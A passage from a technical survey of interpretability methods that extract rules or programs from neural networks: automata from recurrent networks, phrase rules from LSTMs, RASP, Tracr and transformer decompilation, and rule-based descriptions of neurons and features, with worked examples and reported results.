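| aa | accepts | "a" leads from "odd" back to "even" |
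| ab | rejects | "b" stays in "odd" |

The second kind of question is much harder to answer, because nobody can compare the automaton with the network on infinitely many texts. Weiss and colleagues instead compare it with a rough automaton made by grouping the network's states. The rough automaton starts with a single group, so it gives the same answer to every text and disagrees with the L* automaton about "a". Running the network on "a" shows that the rough automaton is wrong, so the method splits its group in two. The two automata then agree, and the search ends.

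If the network accepted "aaa" but the L* automaton rejected it, "aaa" would be a counterexample, and L* would use it to build a larger automaton. Every new state is therefore based on a text that the network processed. However, the two automata can agree with each other while both differ from the network, so the method can't guarantee a correct result.

The method worked well on simple languages. Weiss and colleagues trained networks on the Tomita grammars, seven standard test languages of 0s and 1s, one of which consists of all texts without "000". The method recovered all seven automata, each in under two seconds. They also trained 54 networks on randomly generated automata and allowed 30 seconds for each extraction. In 36 cases the method finished with an automaton for exactly the language the network was supposed to learn. The alternative of cutting each number's range in two did far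 worse, often producing over 60,000 states and still being incomplete after 1,000 seconds.

The method also found errors that ordinary testing had missed. One network learned to recognise balanced parentheses and made no mistakes on about 44,600 training texts. A finite automaton needs a state for each depth of nesting, so none can check every depth. Each counterexample, however, extended the proposed automaton by one level, and the second-to-last was an unbalanced text that the network accepted. A random search for counterexamples reached only depth 2 and found no such error.

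Another network, trained to recognise simple email addresses, correctly classified all 40,000 training texts and all 2,000 test texts. Within seconds, the method found that the network wrongly accepted "25.net". But extraction failed. L* produced a 134-state automaton that was barely better than guessing, and then time ran out. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton could describe what the network had learned.

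Even a perfect automaton of this kind describes a network's answers more than its workings. L* always proposes the smallest automaton that fits the answers collected so far, and the method uses the network's internal numbers only to find counterexamples. The network may internally represent distinctions that never affect its answers, and the automaton will leave them out.

### Phrase rules from an LSTM

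The largest alphabet in these experiments had 38 characters, but a review classifier reads thousands of different words, and an automaton must specify what each word does in every state. In *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks*, Murdoch and Szlam (2017) looked for short phrases instead of an automaton. An LSTM is a recurrent network with gates that control how much of the old state it keeps at each new word.

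The gates make it possible to trace what each word contributes. Let $u_i$ be what word $i$ adds to the state, and let $f_j$ be the share of the existing state that survives word $j$. The final state is then a sum with one term per word:

$$c_T = \sum_{i=1}^{T} \big(f_{i+1} \times f_{i+2} \times \dots \times f_T\big)\, u_i$$

As a simplification, suppose the state is a single number, "great" adds 2 to it, and the next three words preserve 90%, 50% and 80% of it. At the end, the contribution from "great" is 2 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.72.

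Murdoch and Szlam used these terms to calculate how much each word raised the network's score for each label. They rated each phrase by averaging its effect on each label over all its occurrences, then dividing one average by the other. They made an ordered rule list from the highest-rated phrases, which were one to five words long. For example, "hidden gem" indicated a positive review, and "won't be back" indicated a negative one.

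| Task | LSTM correct | Phrase rules correct |
|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 95.3% | 86.5% |
| Sentences from film reviews | 87.3% | 76.2% |
| Questions about films | 80.1% | 74.3% |

These figures measure accuracy, not fidelity, but they do limit what the fidelity could be on the Yelp reviews. Because there are only two labels, the rules and the LSTM disagree only when one is right and the other is wrong. The LSTM was wrong on 4.7% of reviews and the rules on 13.5%, so they disagreed on between 8.8% of reviews, if the rules repeated all the LSTM's mistakes, and 18.2%, if they repeated none. The rules' fidelity was therefore between 81.8% and 91.2%.

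The rules failed when the rest of a sentence changed what a phrase meant. "Gets the job done" is usually praise, so the rules labelled "Still, it gets the job done — a sleepy afternoon rental" positive, while the LSTM correctly labelled it negative. Similarly, the rules counted "mess" as negative in a sentence that called a film a gorgeous, breathtaking mess.

### A programming language for transformers

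Transformers don't work like automata because they carry no state from one word to the next. They process all positions in parallel, one layer after another. An automaton updates its state 100 times to read 100 letters, while a four-layer transformer processes a text of any length in four rounds.

Weiss and colleagues designed RASP to describe this kind of computation. The following program calculates, at each position, what share of the letters so far are "x":

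```
is_x  = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac  = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

For the text "xacx", the first line gives 1, 0, 0, 1. The second selects, for each position, that position and all earlier ones. The third averages the selected values, which gives 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. The first line treats each position separately, as a feed-forward layer does, and the other two move information between positions, as an attention head does. A programmer can therefore tell from a program how many layers and heads it needs. RASP has no loops whose length depends on the input, because a transformer runs a fixed number of layers.

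To see whether a transformer could learn such a program, Weiss and colleagues trained one to count, for each letter in a text, how many different letters occur as often as that letter. It reached 99.9% accuracy. But they had trained its attention to match their program's pattern, so the result shows that a transformer can carry out the program but not that it would discover the program on its own. They report that ordinary training occasionally led to the same solution.

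*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) is a compiler that turns RASP programs directly into transformer weights. It works out which values each variable can take, translates each operation into an attention or feed-forward block, and arranges the blocks in layers. The transformer holds a list of numbers at each position, and each variable has its own places in that list. For the "x" program, the list has 14 numbers: twelve for the input, one for `is_x` and one for `frac`. Two of the four layers carry out the program's operations, and the other two are there only because attention and feed-forward layers have to alternate.

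Compiled networks are useful for testing methods of explanation because their true program is known. Researchers have also used them to practice recovering programs from weights. *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (2024) describes a model that learns to recover RASP code from the weights of networks compiled by Tracr. This approach may not work as well on ordinary networks, since Tracr's are unusually tidy. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes, among the differences, that compiled networks make all-or-nothing choices about where to attend, often have surplus layers, and use much longer lists of numbers than trained networks.

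### Decompiling a trained transformer

Huang and colleagues extract programs from transformers trained in the standard way, whereas Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, modified the transformer to make it interpretable by design. Huang and colleagues test an idea from *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) and later theory, that a transformer trained on short inputs tends to succeed on longer ones when a short RASP program exists for the task. If that is because the network contains such a program, it should be possible to extract the program.

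They begin by rewriting the whole network as a program in D-RASP, a dialect in which attention can be graded instead of all-or-nothing. The rewriting is exact under one assumption, which concerns layer normalisation. This operation rescales the list of numbers $x$ at a position by dividing it by its own spread. Huang and colleagues assume that a constant can replace this changing divisor with almost no effect on the network's output:

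$$\frac{x - \bar{x}}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(x) + \epsilon}}\,\gamma + \beta \quad\rightarrow\quad (x - \bar{x})\,\gamma' + \beta$$

The assumption keeps the parts of a sum separate. If a list is the sum of a part for the letter and a part for its position, dividing it by 2 halves both parts. But if the divisor depends on the whole list, changing one part also rescales the other, so nobody can describe either part on its own.

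With the parts separate, attention can be multiplied out. A head compares two positions by multiplying their lists, much as one multiplies two brackets:

$$(t + p)(t' + p') = tt' + tp' + pt' + pp'$$

Here $t$ and $t'$ stand for the two letters, and $p$ and $p'$ for their positions. The network's weights turn each of the four products into a table. The table for $tt'$ has a row and a column for each letter, and each entry shows how much one letter attracts attention from another. A person can read this table even if the network represents each letter by 256 numbers that mean nothing individually.

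The complete program for a network with four layers and four heads per layer has 16,201,616 lines, far too many to read. The program for a network with one layer and one head has 13 lines, but each further layer works on everything that the earlier layers produced. With four heads per layer, the number of variables grows tenfold with each layer, from 2 to 20, 200 and 2,000. In the fourth layer, each of the four heads compares every pair of the 2,000 variables, which takes 4 × 2,000², or 16 million, lines.

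Huang and colleagues shorten it by ablation, replacing the signals of individual connections with constants. Testing the connections one by one would be slow, so a training procedure adjusts all of them together to minimise

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\text{original} \,\|\, \text{pruned}) + \lambda \times \text{expected number of connections kept}$$

The first term measures how far the pruned network's probabilities are from the original ones, and a larger $\lambda$ leads to a shorter program. The procedure removes connections between whole parts of the network before moving on to individual paths and tables, so it never has to write out all 16 million lines.

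The last step replaces the remaining tables with named operations from a small library. For instance, "k==q" stands for a table that matches each letter only with itself, and "k==q-1" stands for one that picks the preceding position. If no named operation works well enough, the method simplifies the table by pushing its entries towards zero and whole numbers, and a person has to interpret the result.

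### The most frequent letter

One of the tasks was to find the most frequent letter in a string. The 16,201,616-line program for this task shrank to three steps, given here in simpler notation:

```
1. shares = average(tokens so far)
2. scores = multiply(shares, letters by 10000,
                     markers by 0)
3. answer = softmax(scores)
```

For the string "hello", the network receives seven tokens, the five letters plus a marker at each end. The first line averages over all seven and gives each token's share. The second multiplies each letter's share by 10,000 and uses the result as that letter's score, while the markers get nothing. The third turns the scores into probabilities.

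| | h | e | l | o | each marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share (line 1) | 1/7 | 1/7 | 2/7 | 1/7 | 1/7 |
| Score (line 2) | 1,429 | 1,429 | 2,857 | 1,429 | 0 |
| Probability (line 3) | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 1 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

Without the exception for markers, a string with a single letter would produce a tie, since the letter and both markers would each have a share of 1/3. Huang and colleagues explain that the shares determine the answer with no further processing. A one-layer network trained on the same task yielded an equivalent three-line program.

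The program for copying a list of distinct numbers uses the mechanism from the "Aunt Sally" example. Suppose the list is 14, 23, 6, 9 and the network has just written 23. One attention step labels each position with the number before it, so the position holding 6 is labelled 23. A second step finds that label and copies the 6.

For parentheses nested up to four deep, an automaton would need a state for each depth and would move up or down with each symbol. The transformer's program instead recounts the parentheses at each position. Averaging gives shares rather than counts, so the program uses the share of the starting marker, which occurs once, as its unit. After "((()", the five tokens are three opening parentheses, one closing parenthesis and one marker, with shares of 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. The difference between the opening and closing shares is 2/5, less than four times the marker's share,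 so another opening parenthesis is allowed. The text can't end yet, because the opening and closing shares are unequal.

### Where decompilation succeeded

Huang and colleagues trained networks on 11 algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and copying, and 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. The training inputs had up to 50 tokens and the test inputs up to 150. For each task, they chose the network that did best on long inputs. They called a decompilation successful if, on at least 90% of inputs, the program made the same prediction as the network at every position that counted in training.

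| Type of task | Did the network generalise to longer inputs? | Tasks | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | yes | 8 | 8 |
| Algorithmic | no | 3 | 0 |
| Formal language | yes | 14 | 9 |
| Formal language | no | 3 | 0 |

One of the three algorithmic failures was the task of deciding whether a string of bits has an even number of 1s. An automaton needs only two states for this, but the best transformer was right on just 63% of the longest strings. Weiss and colleagues recovered automata for all seven Tomita grammars from recurrent networks, while Huang and colleagues recovered programs for three of them from transformers. The comparison is rough because the two experiments trained and tested their networks differently, but it fits the view that automata suit recurrent networks and programs suit transformers.

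A threshold of 90% allows a program to disagree with its network on one input in ten. The final step, replacing tables with named operations, can also reduce fidelity. In two of the published programs, it lowered the match from 92% to 80% and from 94% to 86%, although the average over all the main networks stayed at 95%.

Reading the programs also takes more human work than their short listings suggest. Named operations replaced only 34% of the tables that direct attention, 30% of those that produce output scores, and 19% of the feed-forward operations. To understand the rest, Huang and colleagues examined pictures of the tables and sample inputs and outputs. The sorting program has five lines, but its main step is a large table of learned numbers, and a reader has to notice that this table favours the smallest number greater than the current one.

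### What a failure means

Huang and colleagues think a network that can't handle longer inputs probably relies on a tangle of shortcuts, in which case there is no short program to find. Weiss and colleagues suspected something similar about the email network. Huang and colleagues therefore don't fault their method for failing on such a network. They accept that the method can also miss a short program that exists, but they consider this uncommon.

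The parentheses tasks give some reason for doubt. The method succeeded for maximum depths of 2, 4 and 12 but failed for depth 3, even though the depth 3 network was right on all of the longest inputs. A short program for depth 3 exists, since changing the 4 to a 3 in the depth 4 program gives one. The network may not use that program. But the method failed because its assumption about layer normalisation didn't hold, and a network whose calculation depends on the changing divisor might still follow a simple procedure that the method can't express.

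Some other evidence favours Huang and colleagues. When they kept the original layer normalisation and only removed connections, most of the networks that had failed still needed a large share of their connections. Earlier theory also implies that a closely related RASP dialect can't represent one of the five languages where networks generalised but decompilation failed.

Six networks were almost perfect on inputs of up to 50 tokens but did badly on the longest ones. When Huang and colleagues required a match only on the shorter inputs, they could decompile three of the six. Decompiling those three had originally failed because the program also had to reproduce their erratic behaviour on long inputs. A simpler description was available for the inputs the networks could handle.

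The link between generalising and decompiling also weakened when training was repeated with ten random seeds per task. All ten networks that copied strings without repeated pairs of tokens generalised, but only seven could be decompiled into programs. On a task with three interleaved strings, two networks could be decompiled although none of the ten generalised. Only one of the ten counting networks generalised, so the success rates in the table apply to carefully selected networks.

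A failed decompilation is therefore weak evidence about any single network. Testing the method on networks with a known program would give a better estimate of how often it misses a program. Tracr could supply such networks, but they have no layer normalisation, so they wouldn't test the assumption that failed for the depth-3 parentheses.

### From small networks to language models

The networks in these experiments were tiny versions of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. They had one to four layers, with at most four heads per layer, and each network learned one artificial task. They also represented positions in an older way than most current LLMs do.

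Program size alone makes it difficult to extend this approach to much larger models. The count that gives 16 million lines for four layers gives about $6 \times 10^{32}$ lines for the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. Removing connections in stages avoids writing out the full program, but the result is short only if nearly all of the connections are unnecessary. Layer normalisation may be less of an obstacle. Huang and colleagues cite experiments by other researchers who fine-tuned language models to work without the changing divisor, with little loss of performance. The recovered program would, however, describe the fine-tuned model rather than the original.

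In their ICML 2026 slides, Huang and colleagues say that an LLM as a whole probably can't be reduced to a short program. Their paper attributes this to the extreme variety of the training data, which involve grammar, knowledge of the world and much else. They think LLMs may contain short subprograms for particular tasks, and leave the search for these to future work. The copying mechanism is the most promising candidate, since other researchers have found attention heads that work this way in real language models.

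A subprogram would need a different standard of success from the one used for the small networks. When an LLM reaches "Aunt" for the second time, the copying mechanism favours "Sally", but grammar or the plot may favour another word, so the subprogram can't be expected to match 90% of the model's predictions on all texts. Its author would have to state which texts it applies to and measure its precision on those.

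## Rules for the neurons and features inside a model

A single neuron or feature inside an LLM may follow a rule that fits on one line, even if no short program describes the whole model. Researchers usually describe neurons and features with an English phrase written by another language model. Rules are meant to replace these phrases with something easier to test.

### Descriptions in ordinary English

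The best-known collection of such phrases comes from *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023). Researchers at OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019 with 1.5 billion parameters. They gave GPT-4 texts with the neuron's activity marked on each token, and it wrote a phrase such as "days of the week". GPT-4 then predicted the activity on each token from the phrase alone. The score was the correlation between these predictions and the real activity, so a perfect description would score 1. Only about 1,700 descriptions, or 0.6%, scored at least 0.8.

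In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 descriptions from this top group. They treated each description as a rule that the neuron is active on everything that fits it and on nothing else. To find false alarms, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the description and put each into a sentence. To find omissions, they searched a large collection of texts for strings that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether each one fit the description.

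Average precision was 0.64 and average recall 0.50. One neuron supposedly responded to days of the week, but it was active on "Wednesday" in one sentence and inactive on "Thursday" in another. Another neuron, which supposedly responded to the names of mathematicians, scientists and artists, responded to Einstein but not to Stephen Hawking.

These errors did not show up in GPT-4's scores because each score used only ten texts, five on which the neuron was most active and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds to "2000" but not to "2001", and its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". If one text in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random texts contains it is about 0.5%, so the false half of the description almost never lowers the score. Among the 300 descriptions, higher scores were not associated with better results on the new test (the correlation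 was −0.1).

Huang, Geiger and colleagues also tested whether the model uses these neurons as the descriptions suggest. For example, if one neuron represents the year, then copying its value from a run on "The year after 2000 is" into a run on "The year after 2023 is" should change the answer from 2024 to 2001. The researchers tried such swaps on tasks about numbers, verb tenses and capital cities. They ranked the neurons by how well GPT-4's descriptions of them matched the concept, then swapped the values of the top few percent.

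On most tasks, this worked no better than swapping randomly chosen neurons. Choosing neurons whose activity correlated with the concept worked much better, so the neurons did contain the information. But it was spread over hundreds of neurons, and swapping a single one never changed the answer in this way on any task tested.

Ambiguous wording in the descriptions also caused problems. For example, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" leaves it unclear whether question marks count. More than 30% of the descriptions contained the words "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items". One could train an LLM to use such phrases in a fixed way, but people would then have to learn their meanings. Huang, Geiger and colleagues thought a language that already has exact meanings, such as a programming language, might be better.

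### Logical formulas and graphs

Some researchers had already tried more exact descriptions. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, described neurons with formulas that join concepts from a fixed list with "and", "or" and "not". They scored each formula by its overlap with the neuron's activity:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\text{places where the formula holds and the neuron is active}}{\text{places where the formula holds or the neuron is active}}$$

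Suppose a neuron in an image model is active on 40 image patches. The label "water" applies to 60 patches, including 30 of those 40, so its overlap with the neuron is 30 shared patches out of 70 covered by either, or 0.43. If 25 of the other 30 water patches are blue and none of the shared ones are, "water and not blue" applies to 35 patches, and the overlap rises to 30/45, or 0.67.

There are too many possible formulas to try them all, so Mu and Andreas used the same kind of beam search as Anchors, extending the ten best formulas by one concept at a time. This search can miss the best formula. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) presents an exact search that is guaranteed to find it. With either search, the formulas cover only a neuron's strongest activity. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) point out in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered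 Compositional Explanations* that this is a limitation, because a neuron may respond weakly to quite different things. They propose a separate formula for each range of activity.

*Neuron to Graph* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) represents each neuron in a language model as a graph of the tokens that activate it and the tokens that have to come before them. For example, one neuron in the earlier paper *N2G* (2023) responds to "except" when one of several other tokens precedes it. The graph also works as a small program that predicts where the neuron will be active in new text. Researchers can compare these predictions directly with the neuron's activity, without asking an LLM to interpret the description. But the graph needs an entry for every word that can fill a position, so to describe a neuron that responds to colours, it would have to list the colours.

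### Semantic regexes

Programmers search text for patterns of characters with regular expressions, or regexes. Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, extended the idea to patterns of meaning, so that one condition can cover all colours. These are the main components of their language:

| Component | Example | Text that matches |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol (an exact string) | `[:symbol color:]` | "color" |
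| Lexeme (any form of a word) | `[:lexeme color:]` | "colors", "coloring" |
| Field (any word of a kind) | `[:field color:]` | "red", "blue" |
| Sequence | `[:field political title:][:field last name:]` | "President Lincoln" |
| Optional part | `[:symbol a:][:field color:]?[:field flower:]` | "a red rose", "a daisy" |
| Context | `@{:context political affiliations:}([:symbol left:])` | "left" in an election report, but not in "turn left" |

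A vertical bar means "or", so `[:field color:]([:symbol and:]|[:symbol or:])[:field color:]` matches both "black and white" and "green or yellow". Boggust and colleagues examined thousands of features and added components until they could describe every one.

They tested the language on features from sparse autoencoders for GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial LLM, a short explanation of the grammar and ten texts on which a feature was most active, and had it write a semantic regex. It also wrote free-text descriptions in two established formats, one based on the method of Bills and colleagues.

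GPT-4o-mini then graded all the descriptions in several ways. In one test, it wrote new texts to fit a description, and the researchers checked whether these activated the feature. Descriptions that are too broad do badly on this test. In other tests, it picked out the activating texts from a mixture, which is hard when the description is too narrow. In a further test, GPT-4o-mini compared what the model under study wrote when the researchers strengthened the feature with what it wrote when they ablated it, and judged whether the description fit.

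Semantic regexes were about as accurate as free text, but the statistical evidence for this is less complete than the summary suggests. A formal test that semantic regexes were at most 5% worse succeeded on the writing test for all three sets of features, but on only two of the other measures, for one set each. Semantic regexes did significantly better than the format based on Bills and colleagues on several measures.

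The clearest advantages were in length and consistency:

| | Semantic regexes | Free text, format based on Bills and colleagues | Free text, longer format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median length in characters | 41 | 55 | 139 |
| Identical wording on repeated runs | 33.6% | 12.2% | 0% |

The second row covers only five features per layer of GPT-2 small, each of which GPT-4o-mini described five times from different samples of activating texts. Identical wording is also a harsh standard for free text, since differently worded phrases can mean the same thing. But a program can detect identical wording, which helps when a model has several features that do the same job. For example, two features from different layers of Gemma were both active on "Advertisement". Their free-text descriptions were "the word Advertisement" and "advertisement markers", but both received the regex `[:symbol Advertisement:]`.

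Repeated runs still produced different regexes about two times in three, partly because the language allows several ways to describe the same pattern. The language also doesn't specify whether `[:symbol fruit:]` matches "Fruit", so GPT-4o-mini sometimes listed both spellings and sometimes only one.

Fields can also be vague, as ordinary language is. One feature was active on famous musicians such as Taylor Swift, and its regex was `[:field musician:]`. This regex seems to match "guitarist" too, which Boggust and colleagues consider a wrong prediction. Using a field requires deciding what belongs in it, and in these tests an LLM usually made that decision.

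Because the components are standardised, they can be counted. Boggust and colleagues had regexes written for 1,000 features in every layer and found that later layers needed more components and more fields. They conclude that later layers represent more complex patterns, which agrees with other research. Some of the long regexes may have a less interesting cause, since a feature that mixes unrelated things also gets a long list of alternatives. (They also tested whether people could use the regexes.)

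### Rules from attention weights

Descriptions based on the texts that activate a feature can easily miss what keeps it inactive. For example, someone who sees only reviews that activate a feature has no reason to suspect that one extra word would switch it off. Friedman and colleagues instead derived rules from the formula that attention heads use.

When a head processes the word "speaks", it looks back at the earlier words. Each earlier word $i$ has an attention score $s_i$, which determines its share $a_i$ of the head's attention. It also has a value score $v_i$, which measures how far the word pushes a given output feature up or down. The activity of the output feature is

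$$\max\Big(0,\ \sum_i a_i v_i\Big), \qquad \text{where } a_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

The shares add up to 1, so a word can gain attention only if others lose it.

As an invented example, take an output feature that makes "English" more likely as the next word. "Vancouver" has an attention score of 2 and a value score of +1. The only other word is neutral, with both scores at 0. The share of "Vancouver" is then

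$$\frac{e^2}{e^2 + e^0} = \frac{7.39}{8.39} = 0.88$$

and the feature's activity is also 0.88. Now add "Montreal", with an attention score of 3 and a value score of −1:

| Earlier words, plus the neutral one | Share of "Vancouver" | Share of "Montreal" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Vancouver" once | 0.88 | – | 0.88 |
| "Vancouver" once, "Montreal" once | 0.26 | 0.71 | −0.45 |
| "Vancouver" three times, "Montreal" once | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.05 |

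"Montreal" receives most of the attention and pushes the sum below zero, so the feature becomes inactive. Reactivating it requires three mentions of "Vancouver".

The three rows show three types of rule. A skip-gram rule, "Vancouver … speaks → English", requires one word to come somewhere before another. An absence rule requires a distractor, here "Montreal", to be absent. A counting rule depends on how often words occur.

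Both kinds of score come from the head's weights. Let $d_k$ be the direction of a feature at the earlier word, such as "Canadian city", let $d_q$ be the direction of a feature at the current word, and let $u$ be the direction that detects the output feature. With the head's weight matrices $W_V$, $W_Q$ and $W_K$, the scores for these features are

$$\text{value}(k) = d_k^\top W_V^\top u, \qquad \text{attention}(q,k) = d_q^\top W_Q^\top W_K d_k$$

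If several features are active at a word, its value score is the sum of their values, each multiplied by how active the feature is. The attention score is a similar sum over all pairs of features at the two words. Calculating the scores for individual features requires no example texts, so it can reveal a distractor that is missing from every text a person would look at.

Friedman and colleagues used sparse autoencoders with 24,576 features each for the inputs, which gives about 604 million possible pairs for every output feature. To narrow these down, they took the 100 earlier-word features with the highest value scores and matched each with the 100 current-word features that attend to it most. They ranked the resulting 10,000 pairs in two ways, first by multiplying each pair's value and attention scores, and then by using sample texts to estimate how much a small change to each pair would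 affect the output feature. The second ranking caught more of the output feature's activity with fewer pairs, but with lower precision.

### What the attention rules capture

Friedman and colleagues applied the method to 100 features from each of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small. Some features had simple rules, such as one in the first layer that mainly followed the skip-gram "If … then". Another feature responded to various texts about driving and took more skip-grams to describe, such as "vehicle … cruise" and "truck … seat".

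Around 100 skip-gram rules per feature were enough to describe a majority of the features well. Features in later layers generally needed more rules, and the rules still fit them less well. The researchers gave each head 2,048 output features, so at 100 rules each, the attention layers of this small model would need up to 29 million rules.

Absence rules were common. For each output feature, the researchers took the strongest pair and looked for a distractor that attracts more attention and has a negative value score. They found one for most features, and the share rose in later layers. For the first layer, they report a share of over a quarter in the abstract but over a third in the introduction.

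One feature in the first layer responds to the ends of web addresses, through the pair "://" and "com". If "twitter" also occurs, it draws attention away from "://" and suppresses the feature. The value score of "twitter" is barely negative (−0.007, against 0.119 for "://"), so it probably suppresses the feature mainly by taking attention. A reader looking at the texts that activate this feature most would probably describe it as "ends of web addresses" and miss the exception.

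To check that distractors have this effect, Friedman and colleagues took texts that activated a first-layer feature and added one to four copies of the distractor at the beginning. The feature's average activity fell as they added more copies. In ordinary text, 5% to 25% of the examples that contained a skip-gram pattern also contained its distractor, depending on the layer.

The tests of the skip-gram rules barely penalized a rule for omitting such an exception. Half of the test texts were the ones that activated the feature most, and the other half were random texts that did not activate it. Hardly any random text contains "://", "com" and "twitter" together, so a rule without the exception lost almost no precision. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that their test measures precision less strictly than recall. GPT-4's scores for free-text descriptions had the same weakness.

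Counting rules have not been studied much. The researchers isolated only a few examples, including a feature that tends to be more active when "games" occurs several times.

The rules are also harder to interpret in later layers. In the first layer, each input corresponds to a token, so a rule can name words. In later layers, the conditions refer to features that someone still has to interpret, and tracing them back to words through attention alone leaves out the feed-forward layers. The method also assumes that one feature at each position decides the outcome, but "then" might attend to "If" only when the two are close together. An attention rule predicts the output of a single head, so "→ English" means that the head pushes the model towards "English", an effect the rest of the network may cancel.

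### Rules for the effect of ablation

An explanation of when a neuron is active doesn't show whether the model's answer depends on that neuron. *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation* (Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich, 2026) presents MechaRule, a method that finds neurons whose ablation changes whether the model succeeds at a task, then learns rules that predict when this happens. Here, a neuron is a single number in the output that a feed-forward layer adds to the running total.

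The main example is arithmetic with two whole numbers from 0 to 299. The researchers also tried a safety-related task. For arithmetic, the method works as follows:

1. An LLM compares problems that the model solved with problems it got wrong, and proposes conditions that a program can check, such as "the first number is divisible by 3" or "the result is between 175 and 200". RuleSHAP combines the conditions into rules that predict success.
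2. Each rule divides the problems into those it applies to and those it doesn't. A program picks a varied sample from both groups and uses a quick estimate of importance to shortlist neurons.
3. The program ablates groups of neurons and narrows the search down to single neurons that change the outcome of at least about 20% of the problems in either group.
4. For each such neuron, RuleSHAP learns a new rule that predicts which outcomes its ablation will change.

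In the paper's illustration, ablating a neuron changes the answer to 231 − 5 from 226 to 235, but the answer to 12 + 8 stays 20. The final rule is that ablating this neuron changes the outcome if the problem contains a minus sign.

Testing neurons in groups takes far fewer ablations than testing them one at a time. If one neuron among 1,024 matters, testing each separately takes 1,024 ablations. The program can instead ablate all of them together, then each half, then each half of whichever half had an effect, and so on, which takes 21 ablations. MechaRule discards a group only if the upper end of its estimated effect is below 20%.

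The shortcut fails if a neuron has an effect alone but not as part of a group. To see how often this happens, Sovrano and colleagues took one of the starting rules and compared the search with testing every shortlisted neuron individually. For Qwen2-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, the search found 120 of the 160 neurons whose ablation made correct answers wrong. These included all 48 with the strongest effects, and the search needed 2% as many ablations. But it found 11 of the 168 neurons whose ablation made wrong answers correct. Ablating one neuron may repair an answer that was nearly right, but ablating hundreds of others with it will probably cause new errors.

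Over all models and both tasks, MechaRule found 1,749 influential neurons, of which 399 received a rule that predicted the changes well. The arithmetic results were:

| Model | Problems solved | Influential neurons | Neurons with a good rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 71.8% | 135 | 114 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 55.2% | 40 | 12 |
| GPT-J-6B | 2.0% | 310 | 115 |

A rule counts as good here if it has a correlation of at least 0.70 with the actual changes on problems not used to learn it, and applies to at least 0.5% of the relevant problems. With a correlation threshold of 0.90, only 12 of the 399 rules would remain.

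Nearly half of the good arithmetic rules come from GPT-J, which fails at almost every problem, so ablations can turn its correct answers wrong in only 2% of cases. For Qwen2-7B, 114 neurons reached 0.70 on the held-out problems, but only 41 did when Sovrano and colleagues chose and scored the rules on all available problems. This is puzzling because rules normally fit the data used to choose them better than new data, so the exact counts deserve some caution.

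The starting rules about success contributed less than one might expect. MechaRule still found 342 good rules when the problems were divided by similarity inside the network, without any rule, compared with 399 using the starting rules. It found 124 when the labels were scrambled to make the starting rules meaningless. Those 124 may still be true, because each had to predict the effects of ablation on held-out problems. MechaRule can therefore find some usable neurons even from a bad starting point.

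The choice of neutral value made a larger difference. The main experiments replaced a neuron's value with its average, but the neuron may never take that value in practice, so the researchers also tried the observed value closest to the average. For arithmetic on Qwen2-7B, this reduced the number of neurons for which MechaRule could learn any rule from 135 to 50.

Even a good rule of this kind doesn't reveal what the neuron computes. If ablating a neuron spoils only subtractions, the neuron might represent the minus sign, help to calculate the difference, or keep some later step within its normal range. Sovrano and colleagues claim only that the neuron was necessary under their ablation, and do not claim that it is sufficient or that its rule describes a unique mechanism. (How language models do arithmetic is a separate question.)

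### Activity, weights and effects

These methods can all produce an if-then rule for the same part of a network, but the rules make different predictions:

| Method | Evidence for the rule | What the rule predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron graphs and semantic regexes | Texts that activate a neuron or feature | Whether it will be active on another text |
| Attention rules | Weights of an attention head, sometimes with sample texts | Whether a feature of the head's output will be active |
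| MechaRule | Ablation of a neuron | Whether ablating it will change the outcome |

Suppose the shop's review classifier contains a neuron that is active exactly when a review includes "refund", although the label depends only on exclamation marks. The regex `[:symbol refund:]` would describe the neuron's activity perfectly, but ablating the neuron would change no labels. If another neuron detected exclamation marks, MechaRule would produce a rule such as "if the review contains '!', ablating this neuron changes the label". But MechaRule would miss that neuron if a second one carried the same information, even though a description of its activity would still be correct.

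Attention rules show more of the mechanism than a regex does because they include the calculation that activates the feature. They don't show whether the feature matters for the model's final answer. Friedman and colleagues tested their distractors by changing the input and measuring the feature, not the model's next word. For semantic regexes, Boggust and colleagues ran one test of how features affect the output, in which they strengthened and ablated features and examined the resulting text.

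Different tests can also identify different neurons as important. MechaRule shortlists neurons using gradients, which estimate how sensitive the output is to each neuron without ablating it. For arithmetic on Qwen2-7B, 37 of the 50 neurons ranked highest by this estimate were in the last layer, and none were in the fourth or fifth. Of the 50 neurons with the strongest effects when ablated, 42 were in the fourth and fifth layers, so rules written only for the 50 ranked highest by gradient would have left out all 42.

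## Language systems built to decide by rules

The methods so far explain a network after training, so their explanations can be wrong about it. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, takes this as a reason not to use such networks for decisions like parole or medical treatment. She wants models that people can read from the start, so that no separate explanation is needed.

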